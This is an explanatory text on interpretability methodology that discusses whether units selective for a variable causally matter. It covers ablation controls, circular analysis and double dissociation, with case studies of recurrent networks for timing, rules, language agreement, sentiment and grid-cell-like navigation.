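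Eswar and colleagues selected rows whose removal should make a language model refuse harmful requests. As a layer control, they also zeroed the same number of random rows in each layer. The model refused 92.6% of crime-related requests with the selected rows zeroed, compared with an average of 26.4% over three random draws. For medical requests, the figures were 76.8% and 0.3%. The choice of rows within each layer therefore mattered, not just the choice of layers.

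### Repeating the comparison in new networks

A network with 512 units gives 512 pairs of scores, but they all come from one training run. Lazic (2010), in *The problem of pseudoreplication in neuroscientific studies*, describes the error of treating related measurements, such as several from one animal, as independent. He found it in 12% of the papers in one issue of *Nature Neuroscience* and suspected it in another 36%. For a claim about how a kind of network solves a task, the sample size is the number of networks trained from different random seeds.

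Networks trained from different random seeds can develop quite different internal activity. In *Aligned and oblique dynamics in recurrent neural networks*, Schuessler, Mastrogiuseppe and colleagues (2023) trained recurrent networks to produce a rotating signal. Networks that started with small output weights all developed similar internal activity, but those that started with large ones visibly differed from one another. Unit 7 in one network has no particular relation to unit 7 in another, so researchers should compare overlaps, correlations and group effects across seeds instead of individual units.

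### Circular tests

Testing a group of units on the data used to select it exaggerates the group's effect. *Ten common statistical mistakes to watch out for* calls this circular analysis, or "double dipping". For example, *Mechanisms for Handling Nested Dependencies in Neural-Network Language Models and Humans* (2020) describes zeroing each of a recurrent language model's 1,300 units in turn, ranking them by how much this hurt performance on a grammatical task, and then zeroing the top 1 to 10 together on the same task.

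Suppose that no unit had any real effect and that the choice of test sentences added random error with a standard deviation of 1 percentage point to each unit's measured effect. Among 1,300 units, the largest measured loss from zeroing a unit would still be about 3.3 points. Zeroing that unit again on the same sentences would give the same loss, but the expected loss on new sentences would be zero.

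Testing on new data doesn't remove every kind of circularity. Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, selected 12 neurons in a small language model because zeroing them hurt its answers about capital cities. Zeroing all 12 reduced the right answer's lead over the wrong one by 27%, and by 24% on ten new questions. Zeroing random neurons had almost no effect. But when Yavuz replaced the 12 neurons' activity with their activity on other questions, the lead hardly changed. Their activity was nearly the same on every question, so they evidently supplied a constant that the model needed rather than information about a particular capital.

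If a group of units was chosen because zeroing it does harm, zeroing it again will usually do harm too. To learn more about the causal-only group, a researcher has to try a different intervention or predict something that the selection did not guarantee.

### Double dissociation

Suppose that ablating group 1 lowers accuracy on task X from 95% to 60% and leaves accuracy on task Y at 95%. Group 1 may be specialised for X, or X may be the more fragile task, whose accuracy would fall first after any damage to the network.

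Now suppose that ablating group 2 lowers Y to 60% and leaves X at 95%. Together the results form a double dissociation, which rules out fragility as the whole explanation. The proof in *A theory of visibility measures in the dissociation paradigm* is short. Assume that accuracy on both tasks depends on one quantity p, such as the general health of the network:

X = f(p), Y = g(p)

Neither f nor g ever falls as p rises. X is lower after ablating group 1 than after ablating group 2, so p must be lower after ablating group 1. But Y is lower after ablating group 2, which requires the opposite, so one shared quantity can't account for both results. The single deficit is compatible with one shared quantity, because f could be steep where g is flat.

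Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026), in *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, measure the strength of a double dissociation with an index:

index = min(loss on X from group 1, loss on Y from group 2) − max(loss on Y from group 1, loss on X from group 2)

Negative values are set to zero. If the intended losses are 35 and 30 points and the side effects are 5 and 10 points, the index is 30 − 10 = 20 points, or 0.20.

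A flexible search for two groups might produce a dissociation by accident, so Saha and colleagues tested their method on ten recurrent networks that judged either motion or colour. The groups were sets of directions in activity. The dissociation index averaged 0.26, compared with 0.001 for random directions with matched geometry and 0.01 when they repeated the search with shuffled labels.

A real double dissociation shows that two groups of units contribute differently to two tasks, but it does not show that the network has two separate modules. The groups may still share many of the same mechanisms. *Systemic neuropsychology* notes that distributed networks can produce a double dissociation without such modules. *Dissociating visuo-spatial and verbal working memory* uses a model with no dedicated verbal or spatial store to reproduce one found in human memory experiments.

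### Activity that the readout ignores

When a selective unit has no measurable effect, redundancy and self-repair are possible explanations, which joint ablations can test. Another is that the output never uses the unit's activity. For a linear readout,

y = w · h = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + w_N h_N

where h is the list of activities and w the list of readout weights. Adding a pattern δ to the activity changes the output by w · δ. If δ is orthogonal to w, this is zero by definition. Any activity can be split into a part along w and a remainder:

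h = a·w + h⊥, where a = (w · h)/(w · w)

The remainder, h⊥ = h − aw, has no direct effect on the output, since w · h⊥ = w · h − a(w · w) = 0. With 512 units and one output, h⊥ can vary in 511 dimensions. Activity in these dimensions can therefore track a variable without directly affecting the answer.

A single unit has no direct effect only if its weight is zero, but several units with nonzero weights can cancel one another. If two units have activities s and −s and both have a weight of 1, their contributions always sum to zero, so zeroing both leaves the output unchanged. Zeroing only one changes the output by |s|, so each unit looks important when tested alone.

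In a recurrent network, activity that has no direct effect on the output now may have one later. If a linear network follows h(t+1) = W h(t) and has readout weights w, adding δ to its activity changes the output by w · Wʲδ after j steps. For example, suppose w = (1, 0), so that only unit 1 reaches the readout, and unit 2's only outgoing connection is to unit 1, with a weight of 1. Raising unit 2 by 1 gives δ = (0, 1), which doesn't change the output immediately. At the next step, Wδ = (1, 0), and the output changes by 1. In a linear network with N units, δ has no effect on the output at any step only if w · Wʲδ is zero for every j from 0 to N − 1.

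The test compares the unit's direct and total effects. If both are zero, the readout does not use the unit directly, and the unit probably has no indirect route to the output either, at least on the inputs tested.

Schuessler and colleagues found that the largest patterns of activity can be nearly useless for reading the output. In one of their networks with small output weights, the first two principal components reproduced the rotating signal almost perfectly (R² = 0.99). In a network with large output weights, they explained almost none of it (R² = 0.005), and a good fit took eight components. The reason is visible in

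y = ρ × ‖w‖ × ‖h‖

where ρ is now the alignment between the readout weights and the activity, and ‖w‖ and ‖h‖ are their sizes. The task fixes y, and stable recurrent dynamics prevent ‖h‖ from becoming very small. If ‖w‖ is large, the alignment has to be small. Someone who ranked units by their loadings on the first two components would learn little about the output of such a network.

Neuroscientists have used the same geometry to explain how the motor cortex can prepare a movement without causing it. In the model of *Optimal anticipatory control as a theory of motor preparation*, preparatory activity settles where the muscle readout does not respond to it, but it still sets the starting state for the movement. Lebedev (2017), in *Cortical activity in the null space*, disputes this explanation, arguing that it appears to contradict some earlier results. The standard alternative was that preparatory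 activity is too weak to trigger movement. For eye movements, *Mechanisms that allow cortical preparatory activity without inappropriate movement* describes another solution, a switch in the brainstem that blocks the signal until it is time to move.

### Correlated variables

A unit may track something that usually accompanies the variable of interest. If an agent always moves at about the same speed, a unit that tracks distance travelled will also appear to track elapsed time. Ablating it may have no effect on timing but a large effect on judging distance.

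The best test is to break the correlation between distance and time by varying the agent's speed, then measure the tuning again. When that is impossible, a partial correlation can remove the linear influence of the other variable. Suppose the unit's correlation with distance is 0.9 and the correlation between distance and time is 0.8. Distance alone would then produce a correlation of 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72 between the unit and time. If the measured correlation is also 0.72, the partial correlation with time, controlling for distance, is zero.

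### Gating and dynamics

The opposite mismatch occurs when a unit has little selectivity but a large causal effect. Such a unit may be a gate, like unit C in the toy network, where y = 2BC. A researcher can test this by changing another unit while holding the suspected gate at different values. Raising B by 0.1 raises y by 0.2 when C is 1 but leaves y unchanged when C is 0, so C controls B's effect.

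A unit may also sustain activity that other units need. A brief perturbation can show this if the researcher then follows the rest of the network. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang et al., 2026) describes an experiment on mice that had to prepare a movement and wait. Briefly silencing a motor area in one hemisphere disturbed its preparatory activity, which quickly recovered. When researchers silenced the area in both hemispheres, the activity did not recover before the wait ended. Apparently, either side could sustain the preparation and restore the other, which silencing only one side would not have revealed.

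### The wrong inputs or too coarse a measure

Averaging over all inputs can hide the effect of a unit that matters for only a few of them. If ablating a unit lowers accuracy by 50 points on 1% of inputs and has no effect on the rest, overall accuracy falls by only 0.5 points. Researchers can avoid this problem by reporting effects separately for different kinds of input, including those on which the unit is most active.

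The same problem affects units selected on a single question. In a second experiment, Yavuz used questions with an intermediate step, such as one about *The Lion King* whose answer is Scar but which requires identifying Simba first. For each question, Yavuz chose 12 neurons and replaced their activity with their activity on a simpler question that asked only for the intermediate name. One model then began its answer with that name in 9 of 11 cases. Each group of 12 neurons still worked on rephrased versions of its own question, but had much weaker effects on other questions.

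Accuracy could also miss the 27% fall in Yavuz's first experiment because the right answer stays ahead, so the analysis is worth repeating with a continuous measure. Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026) point out in *Whose Effect Is It?* that counts of changed answers can also hide large effects, because two interventions that both switch the answer count equally even when one moves the log odds much further.

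### An unsuitable intervention

Some mismatches come from the intervention itself, as with Yavuz's capital-city neurons. Zeroing can also miss a unit that matters when active, if its activity was already near zero on the test inputs. A researcher should therefore check how far each intervention changed the unit's activity, and repeat the test using mean ablation and by substituting the unit's activity on other inputs.

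Tanyel and Ayvaz recommend comparing the effect of a trained direction with the effect of copying the network's whole state at the same place. In one small model that judged a film review, a trained direction moved the log odds three times as far as copying the whole final state did. They prove that, to a first approximation, the effects of orthogonal parts add up to the effect of the whole, so if the whole has an effect of 1 and the direction has an effect of 3, the rest must have an effect of about −2. The direction's large effect therefore does not mean that it normally contributes that much to the network's output. Most of the excess disappeared when they trained directions to match the effect of the whole state instead of maximising the change.

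### What each pattern of results supports

Evidence that a component matters does not establish what it does, as Hu and colleagues stress. Each claim in the table applies only to the behaviour and inputs tested, and "harm" means more harm than matched controls cause on new data.

| Pattern of results | Strongest claim it supports |
|---|---|
| The unit is selective, and nobody has intervened on it | The unit carries information about the variable or something correlated with it |
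| The top-k overlap is above k²/N | Selectivity and causal effect are related across units |
| The unit is selective, but suitable interventions on it alone have no effect | The network does not need this unit by itself |
| Ablating all similarly tuned units together has no effect | The network does not need this group |
| The unit has no direct effect but a clear total effect | The unit acts through other units |
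| Zeroing does harm, but mean and resample ablation do not | The network needs the unit's usual level of activity, not its variation |
| Changing the unit alters how strongly another unit affects the output | The unit gates the other unit's effect |
| Patching from a partner input that differs only in the variable produces the partner's answer | The unit can transmit the variable's value to the output |
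| Group 1 harms X and spares Y | Group 1 matters for X, which may simply be the more fragile task |
| Group 1 harms X and spares Y, and group 2 does the reverse | X and Y do not both depend on a single shared quantity |

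## Recurrent networks trained on timing, memory, rules and language

In the echo state network, training adjusted only the readout weights. In fully trained recurrent networks, some studies found that removing the tuned units impaired performance no more than removing other units, while others found that a few tuned units accounted for most of the performance.

### Units that track time

Neuroscientists have found "time cells", which are active at a particular moment in an interval, and "ramping cells", whose activity steadily rises or falls. This activity doesn't by itself show that animals use the cells to keep time. Lin and colleagues looked for both types in simulated agents, where they could remove any unit.

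Fifty agents were trained on each of two tasks. In the duration-comparison task, an agent receives two stimuli, each lasting 10 to 40 time steps, with a gap of 20 steps between them, and has to report which was longer. In the delayed non-match task, which requires memory but no timing, it receives a stimulus on the left or the right, waits 40 steps and then has to choose the other side.

Each agent had 128 long short-term memory (LSTM) units, a type of recurrent unit. An LSTM unit stores a value, and learned gates control when the unit overwrites the value, keeps it or passes it on. The units fed one output that gave the probability of each action and another that estimated future reward for the learning algorithm to use during training.

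Once the agents answered more than 90% of trials correctly, Lin and colleagues froze the weights, recorded 5,000 trials and applied tests from animal research to λ(t), a unit's average activity at step t. A ramping cell had to fit a straight line with a correlation of at least 0.9. A time cell had to have high temporal information:

I = Σ p(t) λ(t) log₂(λ(t)/λ̄)

Here p(t) is the share of the recording spent at step t, and λ̄ is the unit's overall mean activity. A constant unit scores 0, and a unit whose activity is 1 in the first half of the interval and 3 in the second scores 0.38. To pass, a unit had to outscore at least 99 of 100 control curves, which the researchers made by shifting each trial's activity by a random number of steps before averaging. Both types of cell also needed similar curves on odd and even trials, and a unit could count as both types.

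The trained agents had both time cells and ramping cells in both tasks, with more ramping cells in the task that required timing. In untrained networks, almost every unit passed the time-cell test, but none ramped. This is unsurprising because random shifts flatten the test's control curves, so any activity that changes in the same way on every trial will pass. A recurrent network that receives no new input will often drift from its starting state along much the same path each time.

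### Removing the time cells

Lin and colleagues then removed between 5 and 125 units at a time, chosen at random from the time cells, the ramping cells or the whole population. All three kinds of removal lowered performance by similar amounts in both tasks. When the researchers replayed the normal activity of the remaining units, they had to silence many more units to impair performance. They concluded that time and ramping cells contribute largely by sustaining the network's dynamics.

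Two features of the design weaken the evidence from the equal damage, because they make the three results more similar. Time and ramping cells were much more common than in animals, so the random groups probably contained many of them. If 110 of the 128 units were time cells, a random group of 20 would include about 17. And when there weren't enough time or ramping cells to fill a group, the researchers added other units. The experiment therefore shows that time cells matter about as much as randomly chosen units, most of which may also be time cells. Comparing the damage from removing the units with the highest and lowest temporal information would be a better test.

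The replay result is also hard to interpret because the layers after the recurrent units have no memory. A unit active only during the first stimulus therefore has no direct effect on the answer, even if the network relies on it to time the stimulus.

Lin and colleagues also trained a linear regression to read elapsed time from the agents' recurrent activity on correct trials. It was equally accurate on incorrect trials, so inaccurate encoding of time does not seem to explain the agents' errors. Earlier recordings from rat striatum had shown a similar separation between the encoding of time and the animal's judgement of it.

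The clock could still be necessary, because the agent can answer wrongly even when the clock is right. The agent also has to remember the first duration and compare it with the second, and either step can fail. It then draws its answer at random from its action probabilities, so if it gives the right answer a probability of 95%, it will still be wrong on one trial in 20 on average.

### What the time cells may be for

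The estimate of future reward could explain time-related activity in a task that needs no timing. The agents discounted reward by a factor of 0.99 per step, so a reward of 1 that is 40 steps away is worth 0.99⁴⁰ ≈ 0.67. An accurate estimate must therefore rise from 0.67 towards 1 during the delay.

To test this idea, Lin and colleagues trained agents with separate recurrent networks for estimating reward and for choosing actions. Many of these agents struggled to learn the non-match task. In those that learned it, the reward network developed time cells and ramping cells, while units in the action network mostly oscillated and almost none ramped. The ramping units in the original agents may therefore track expected reward, which rises with elapsed time.

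This suggests another reason why removing these units did no special harm. Lin and colleagues measured damage by the agent's choices, and a trained agent doesn't need the reward estimate to make them. Removing a unit that is essential to the estimate might therefore affect those choices no more than removing any other unit.

Two variations on the non-match task changed the units' tuning. When the left side was always the correct choice, the agent no longer needed to remember the first stimulus, and information about it faded from the units during the delay, but time cells still appeared. When the agent could move around a triangular arena during the delay, many units again looked like time cells, but shuffling the times no longer significantly reduced the information in their activity, whereas shuffling the locations did.

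### Units that encode a rule

AlKhamissi, ElNokrashy and colleagues (2022), in *Epiphenomenal representations of abstract rules in a connectionist model*, report a clearer mismatch between selectivity and causal contribution. They trained an agent that combined a recurrent network with an associative memory, a separate store that the network can consult. The task came from neuroscience experiments on monkeys, and the correct response to a second picture depended on whether the current rule was "same" or "different". After training, units in the recurrent network encoded the rule, much as some neurons in the brain do. Ablating these units had minimal effect on performance, while ablating other units could degrade it severely.

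The source is a conference abstract that gives no numbers, so we can't tell how small the minimal effect was. The rule units may never have influenced behaviour, as the researchers conclude, but the associative memory or a code spread across other units might instead have supplied the rule after the rule units were removed.

AlKhamissi and colleagues warn neuroscientists that finding rule cells in a brain region, and finding that damage to the region impairs performance on the task, doesn't show that the rule cells guide the behaviour. The damage also removes the region's other cells, and losing those may cause the impairment.

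AlKhamissi, ElNokrashy and Spranger (2021) ranked units differently in an earlier paper on a similar agent, *The Emergence of Abstract and Episodic Neurons in Episodic Meta-RL*. They trained agents to look at a cross and then choose between two objects, one of which always brought a reward. When a pair of objects reappeared in a later episode, the agent could retrieve its old internal state from memory. A learned gate set how much of each unit's old state to restore.

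The researchers sorted the 256 units by how far this gate opened. For about a quarter of the units, it was at least 90% open. Removing those units cut performance on the first choice between familiar objects by 30% but had little effect on how quickly the agent found the cross. Removing the units with the most closed gates made the agent slower to find the cross and lowered first-choice performance only gradually. The gate may have been a good indicator of a unit's role because it is part of how the network uses the unit's activity.

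### How a memory unit can be tuned and idle

Dinc, Blanco-Pozo and colleagues (2025), in *Latent computing by biological neural networks*, describe a family of recurrent networks in which one set of weights determines a unit's tuning and another determines its effect. In the simplest case, N units jointly maintain a single hidden quantity κ, such as a remembered value:

κ = (1/N) Σ nᵢrᵢ

rᵢ = tanh(mᵢκ)

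The second equation gives unit i's activity, rᵢ, once the network has settled. The "embedding" weight mᵢ sets how strongly κ drives the unit, and so determines its tuning. The "encoding" weight nᵢ sets how strongly the unit feeds back into κ. Despite its name, nᵢ does not affect the unit's tuning. Zeroing the unit immediately changes κ by −nᵢrᵢ/N. If nᵢ is zero and mᵢ is large, the unit follows κ closely but has no effect on κ or on any output the network computes from κ.

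Dinc and colleagues trained a network to remember the sign of the latest pulse on each of two input channels. They then added 100 units with embedding weights but no encoding weights, along with strong random connections throughout the network, so that the added units influenced the activity of the original ones. Pushing the original units changed the memory as expected, but after a push to the added units, the network quickly settled back into its earlier state. A map of the connections would have wrongly suggested that the added units could change the memory, because it would have shown dense links from them to the rest of the network.

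In 100-unit networks that learned a three-channel version of the task, training alone produced few if any units that were tuned but useless, although some were neither tuned nor useful. The embedding, encoding and input weights were strongly correlated across units (pairwise correlations of 0.87, 0.90 and 0.97). Dinc and colleagues expected this in a network that has to solve only one task.

If they are right, selectivity should predict causal effect well in simple networks with a single job, and less well in networks whose units are tuned for other reasons too. Lin and colleagues' agents fit this pattern, since they also had to estimate reward. Real brain areas may fit it as well, because Dinc and colleagues suggest that these areas could use redundant units to pass results to other areas.

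### Position units in a model of active vision

Units' tuning matched their causal effect in a network that had to track its gaze position. The brain receives a copy of each eye-movement command and could use it to predict what the eyes will see next. *Predictive remapping and allocentric coding as consequences of energy efficiency* (Nortmann, Sulewski and Kietzmann, 2025) trained a network with 4,096 hidden units on sequences of seven views of a photograph, along with the direction and length of each upcoming eye movement. The training objective was to keep the total input to every unit as close to zero as possible, as a stand-in for saving energy. The network could do this by predicting the next view and cancelling it.

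The eye-movement signals were relative, such as a shift of 20 pixels to the left. The network evidently added them up, because a linear decoder could read the absolute position of the gaze within the photograph from the hidden units, with an R² of 0.91 for the horizontal coordinate and 0.93 for the vertical one.

Nortmann and colleagues then zeroed the 22 units with the largest decoder weights. The network's energy use rose so much that it no longer did better than a network trained without any eye-movement signals. Zeroing 22 random units made no notable difference. The intact network's feedback tended to cancel the coming view, but after the units with the largest weights were zeroed, it matched the current view, as though the eyes were not going to move.

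The random units were not matched for activity, and the 22 position units were more active than the average hidden unit. This difference in activity may account for some of the difference in energy. It less convincingly explains the switch from the next view to the current one, which is what one would expect if the network lost track of position.

The training goal may also explain why so few units mattered so much. Nortmann and colleagues point out that holding a position requires sustained activity, which uses energy, so confining that activity to a small group of units saves energy. Networks of the same design did not develop the position code when the researchers trained them to recognise objects or to keep their activity stable within a scene.

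### Number units in a language model

In *The emergence of number and syntax units in LSTM language models*, Lakretz, Kruszewski and colleagues (2019) measured the causal effects of units before examining their tuning. They studied an LSTM network with 1,300 hidden units, trained to predict the next word of English Wikipedia text. To continue "the boy near the cars" with "greets" rather than "greet", the network has to retain the subject's number across the intervening plural noun. They zeroed each unit in turn and measured how often the network still gave the correct verb form a higher probability than the incorrect one.

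Of the two units that stood out, one mattered only for singular subjects and the other only for plural ones. The table gives the percentage of correct verb forms, and a dash means a loss of less than 10%.

| Sentence | Intact network | "Singular" unit zeroed | "Plural" unit zeroed |
|---|---|---|---|
| The boy greets | 100 | – | – |
| The boys greet | 100 | – | – |
| The boy near the cars greets | 87.2 | 54.2 | – |
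| The boys near the car greet | 92.0 | – | 48.0 |
| The boys near the cars greet | 99.0 | – | 78.3 |

The activity of both units fits their effects. Each stores the subject's grammatical number and then nearly closes its input gate, so the next noun doesn't overwrite the stored value. Each also has clearly different output weights to singular and plural verb forms, with the signs needed to favour the correct form.

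A search for selective units would have found the two long-range units, but also ten others that serve as the network's short-range memory for number. These ten have similarly divided output weights, and the activity of each predicts the subject's number well while the network is reading the subject. When another noun arrives, they switch to that noun's number. Ablating all ten lowered performance on the easier sentences significantly more than ablating random groups of ten. The two groups are hard to tell apart by their tuning at the subject, but measuring tuning again just before the verb separates them.

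Lakretz and colleagues also tested a group of units chosen by selectivity. They trained a regression to predict how deeply each word is nested in the grammar of its sentence, and selected the few units with unusually large weights. On four of five tests with a noun between subject and verb, ablating these "syntax units" together did more harm than ablating most of 1,000 random groups of the same size. The result on the fifth test fell just short of significance (p = 0.052).

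One of the syntax units stays active from the subject to the verb, and then its activity drops abruptly. Its output weights do not distinguish singular from plural verbs, so the logit lens would not reveal that it matters for agreement. But it has exceptionally strong connections to the gates of the two number units, with signs that would make those units keep their stored values until the verb. Lakretz and colleagues inferred this role from the unit's activity and connections. Zeroing the unit alone did not consistently reduce the network's performance to chance, so other units may share this role.

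### The same units in other networks

The result for English came from one network, although Lakretz and colleagues say that their key findings also held with other random seeds. *Mechanisms for Handling Nested Dependencies in Neural-Network Language Models and Humans* replicates the result more fully in 20 Italian models. In sentences with a plural subject and a singular noun before the verb, zeroing fewer than four units reduced every model's performance to chance. This test was circular, but selecting units on noise could hardly produce such a large effect in all 20 models.

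Output weights and causal effects also agreed. The researchers multiplied each unit's weights to verb forms by its mean activity just before the verb. Averaged over the models, this product decreased steadily down the ablation ranking. In the model they examined most closely, only the top four units clearly separated singular from plural verbs.

A network with only a few long-range number units should struggle to remember the number of two subjects at once, as it must in "The boy that the farmer near the fathers watches knows the daughters". The long-range units are already storing the number of "boy" when "farmer" arrives, and the short-range units then pick up the wrong number from "fathers". As predicted, the Italian model did worse than chance on embedded verbs like "watches". Italian speakers also found these verbs harder but stayed above chance. Correctly predicting the model's errors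 on a new kind of sentence supports the proposed mechanism more strongly than another ablation on the old kind would.

### The sentiment neuron

The best-known selective unit in a recurrent language model is the "sentiment neuron". Radford, Józefowicz and Sutskever (2017), in *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment*, trained an LSTM network to predict the text of Amazon reviews one byte at a time, and found a single unit whose activity indicates whether a review is positive or negative. According to OpenAI's post *unsupervised sentiment neuron*, the researchers noticed it when a linear classifier for sentiment used surprisingly few of the network's 4,096 units. The unit also affects what the network writes, since the researchers could make it produce positive or negative reviews by overwriting the unit's value.

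Donnelly and Roegiest (2019), in *On Interpretability and Feature Representations*, asked how much a sentiment classifier depends on the sentiment neuron. They trained classifiers on the activity of all the network's units, all units except the sentiment neuron, and the sentiment neuron alone. The table shows the classifiers' accuracy in per cent.

| Reviews | All units | Without the neuron | Neuron alone |
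|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford Sentiment Treebank | 91.76 | 91.87 | 88.52 |
| Rotten Tomatoes | 87.52 | 86.96 | 84.52 |
| Amazon customer reviews | 91.38 | 90.72 | 88.33 |
| IMDB | 92.28 | 91.77 | 91.46 |

The sentiment neuron alone does nearly as well as all 4,096 units, yet removing it lowers performance by at most 0.7 points. On the Stanford reviews, a classifier that used 100 randomly chosen units usually beat the sentiment neuron. Donnelly and Roegiest concluded that the network holds a meaningful amount of information about sentiment outside that neuron.

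As with the spatial units in object-recognition networks, the researchers removed the neuron only from the inputs of a retrained classifier, not from the network itself. So their result doesn't conflict with the experiment on generated text, which shows that the neuron can steer the model's writing. Neither experiment shows whether the model needs the neuron to write a consistently positive or negative review. To test this, one could hold the neuron at its average value while the model continues reviews whose sentiment is already clear.

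### Choosing which units to perturb

Neuroscientists can now use light to stimulate chosen neurons in a living brain, so they need a way to choose them. In the conference abstract *Enhancing the causal predictive power in recurrent network models of neural dynamics*, Zhang and a co-author (2025) note that stimulating neurons chosen for their task selectivity often has weak or counter-intuitive effects. One alternative is to train a recurrent network to reproduce the recorded activity and test perturbations on the network before stimulating the brain.

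Zhang and a co-author tested this plan on a case where they knew the right answer. They trained a network of 200 units on a delayed decision task and used it as a stand-in for the brain. They then trained several "twins" to copy its behaviour and the activity of every unit. The twins did this almost perfectly, but their connections differed considerably from the original's. When the researchers applied the same perturbation to the original and to a twin, the two diverged drastically. Hawes and Nolan likewise found that units with similar activity in networks trained to navigate could differ markedly in their effect on behaviour (*High-rank connectivity scaffolds support precision and generalisation in recurrent neural networks*, 2026).

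A two-unit example shows how this can happen. In Dinc and colleagues' notation, let κ = (n₁r₁ + n₂r₂)/2, and let κ drive both units equally, so their activities are always the same. Suppose both activities are 0.8. The table shows κ immediately after each change.

| Encoding weights (n₁, n₂) | No change | Unit 1 set to zero | Both units raised by 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 0) | 0.8 | 0 | 0.9 |
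| (1, 1) | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.9 |
| (0, 2) | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.9 |

The three networks behave identically without intervention, so recordings of their normal activity cannot show whether unit 1 is essential or useless. Raising both units together has the same effect in all three, because the units normally rise and fall together and the networks all respond to that in the same way.

Zhang and a co-author found something similar on a larger scale. The original network and all its twins shared the same low-rank connectivity, a simple pattern of connections that drives task-related activity. Perturbations aligned with this pattern had highly consistent effects across the networks. A model fitted to recordings may therefore be a reliable guide to which combinations of neurons to stimulate, even when it can't accurately predict the effect of stimulating an arbitrary set.

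## Recurrent networks trained to navigate

Luo, Mok and Love found place-like units in networks that only recognise objects, and one of their reviewers wanted to see such units disabled in a network that navigates. Several groups have done experiments of this kind. In two of them, units that resemble the brain's grid cells mattered no more than other units. In some networks, though, a different kind of tuning was a good guide to which units were important.

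### Path integration and grid cells

An animal can keep track of its position in the dark by adding up its own movements. Neuroscientists call this path integration:

x(t+1) = x(t) + v(t)Δt

Here x is the estimated position, v is the velocity and Δt is the length of a time step. An error at any step stays in the estimate, and later errors add to it.

Many neuroscientists think that mammals use grid cells for this. Grid cells lie in the medial entorhinal cortex, a region with connections to and from the hippocampus. Each one is active at many places in a room, and these places form a hexagonal lattice. Researchers measure how closely a unit resembles a grid cell by mapping its activity across the room, correlating the map with shifted copies of itself to bring out any repeating pattern, and then rotating the result. One version of the grid score is

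grid score = r(60°) − r(90°)

where r is the correlation between the pattern and its rotated copy. A hexagonal lattice looks the same after a turn of 60° but not after a turn of 90°, so it scores high. A square lattice scores low.

### Removing grid units from the readout

Networks that learn path integration often develop units with high grid scores. In *Explaining heterogeneity in medial entorhinal cortex with task-driven neural networks*, Nayebi, Attinger and colleagues (2021) trained many such networks. At each step a network received a simulated animal's velocity, and in most versions it had to output the activity of a set of place cells at the animal's current location. The researchers then used the networks' units to predict recordings from the medial entorhinal cortex of mice. The best network accounted for nearly all of the explainable variation.

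Most neurons in this region are neither grid cells nor border cells. Nayebi and colleagues call them heterogeneous because their tuning is irregular. To test whether such units matter in the trained network, the researchers zeroed every unit with a grid score above 0.3 and compared the damage with that from zeroing the same number of randomly chosen heterogeneous units, repeating the random draw 100 times. They did the same for units with a border score above 0.5, then repeated both tests with stricter thresholds.

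They ran the tests on their best network and on an LSTM network that fitted the recordings about as well. Even at the loosest thresholds, where grid units made up 21% to 24% of the layer and border units 16% to 20%, the loss of performance was at most 1% to 4%. At strict thresholds, removing grid or border units did about as much harm as removing heterogeneous ones. At loose thresholds, removing grid units did slightly more harm than removing heterogeneous units in the best network and slightly less in the LSTM network.

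These results are weak evidence about path integration itself. In both networks, the researchers zeroed units in a layer between the recurrent circuit and the output. This can't disturb the position that the recurrent circuit is storing, so the experiment measures how much the units help to read that position out. The readout is also so redundant that losing almost a quarter of the layer has little effect, which makes it hard to detect whether one group of units is more important than another.

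### Removing units from the recurrent circuit

In *Coherently remapping toroidal cells but not Grid cells*, Schøyen, Pettersen and colleagues (2023) removed units from the recurrent circuit. Their network had 4,096 recurrent units and learned to path-integrate in three environments with the same square floor. The simulated place cells had different preferred locations in each environment.

Schøyen and colleagues sorted the units into 18 clusters by how each unit's activity map correlated with rotated copies of itself. Three clusters contained band-like units, which were active in parallel stripes across the floor. The stripes of each cluster lay at about 60° to those of the other two. The researchers called the 604 band-like units toroidal because their joint activity formed a torus, the surface of a doughnut.

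Band units should produce a torus. As the animal crosses the stripes, a set of band units goes through a cycle and returns to its starting state, so an angle can describe its activity. Two sets that track movement in different directions give two independent angles, which together define a point on a torus. Experimenters have found the same shape in the joint activity of real grid cells.

Yet most of the toroidal units did not have high grid scores. Only 56 of them were among the 604 highest-scoring units, whereas two unrelated lists of that size would share 604²/4,096 ≈ 89 units on average. The true shortfall is probably larger, because 954 units were silent all over the floor and presumably belong on neither list. Excluding them raises the overlap expected by chance to 604²/3,142 ≈ 116.

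Schøyen and colleagues silenced units by setting all their incoming weights to zero. They removed ten units at a time and measured the error in the network's position estimate after 20 steps. Removing units with high grid scores increased the error about as much as removing random units, while removing toroidal units increased it far more. Once they had removed 200 toroidal units, the remaining ones no longer formed a torus, and the network could hardly path-integrate.

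Random removal is a weak baseline because the random groups presumably included many of the silent units. If so, the units with high grid scores mattered less than a typical active unit. The groups also weren't matched for activity or for the size of their outgoing weights. The researchers repeated the removals 30 times with different draws, but the 604 toroidal units come from one trained network. Still, the gap between the toroidal units and the others was large, and it grew as the torus broke down.

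Schøyen and colleagues also removed 100 units and tracked the error over the 20 steps. When the removed units were grid-like, the error stayed almost constant. An error in path integration should grow with each step, so they suggest that the grid units help to turn the stored position into place-cell activity. That would also fit the small effects in Nayebi and colleagues' readout layer.

Schøyen and colleagues chose both groups of units from recorded activity alone, and one group did contribute to the network's performance, so the result doesn't simply show that tuned units contribute nothing. A researcher who looked only for the hexagonal pattern known from the brain would have missed that group.

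### The case that grid cells serve path integration

Dorrell and Whittington (2026), in *If Grid Cells are the Answer, What is the Question?*, review two decades of theory and experiment and conclude that grid cells serve path integration. A central part of their case is that grid cells come in modules, and the cells in each module have the same lattice, shifted by different amounts.

A corridor divided into stretches of 10 cm shows why this is useful. Suppose a module has three cells that are active in turn, one per stretch, so that the pattern repeats every 30 cm. Whenever cell 1 is active and the animal walks 10 cm to the right, cell 2 becomes active next, so the same rule updates the module everywhere in the corridor. This module alone can't distinguish places 30 cm apart. With a second module of four cells, which repeats every 40 cm, the seven cells together give each of the first 12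 stretches its own combination of active cells.

Aligned lattices would be an odd design if the brain only needed to encode position efficiently, because all the cells in a module fail to distinguish the same places. Dorrell and Whittington show that theories based on efficient coding alone can produce hexagonal lattices, but not ones that line up within a module. The lattices do line up when the theory also requires path integration.

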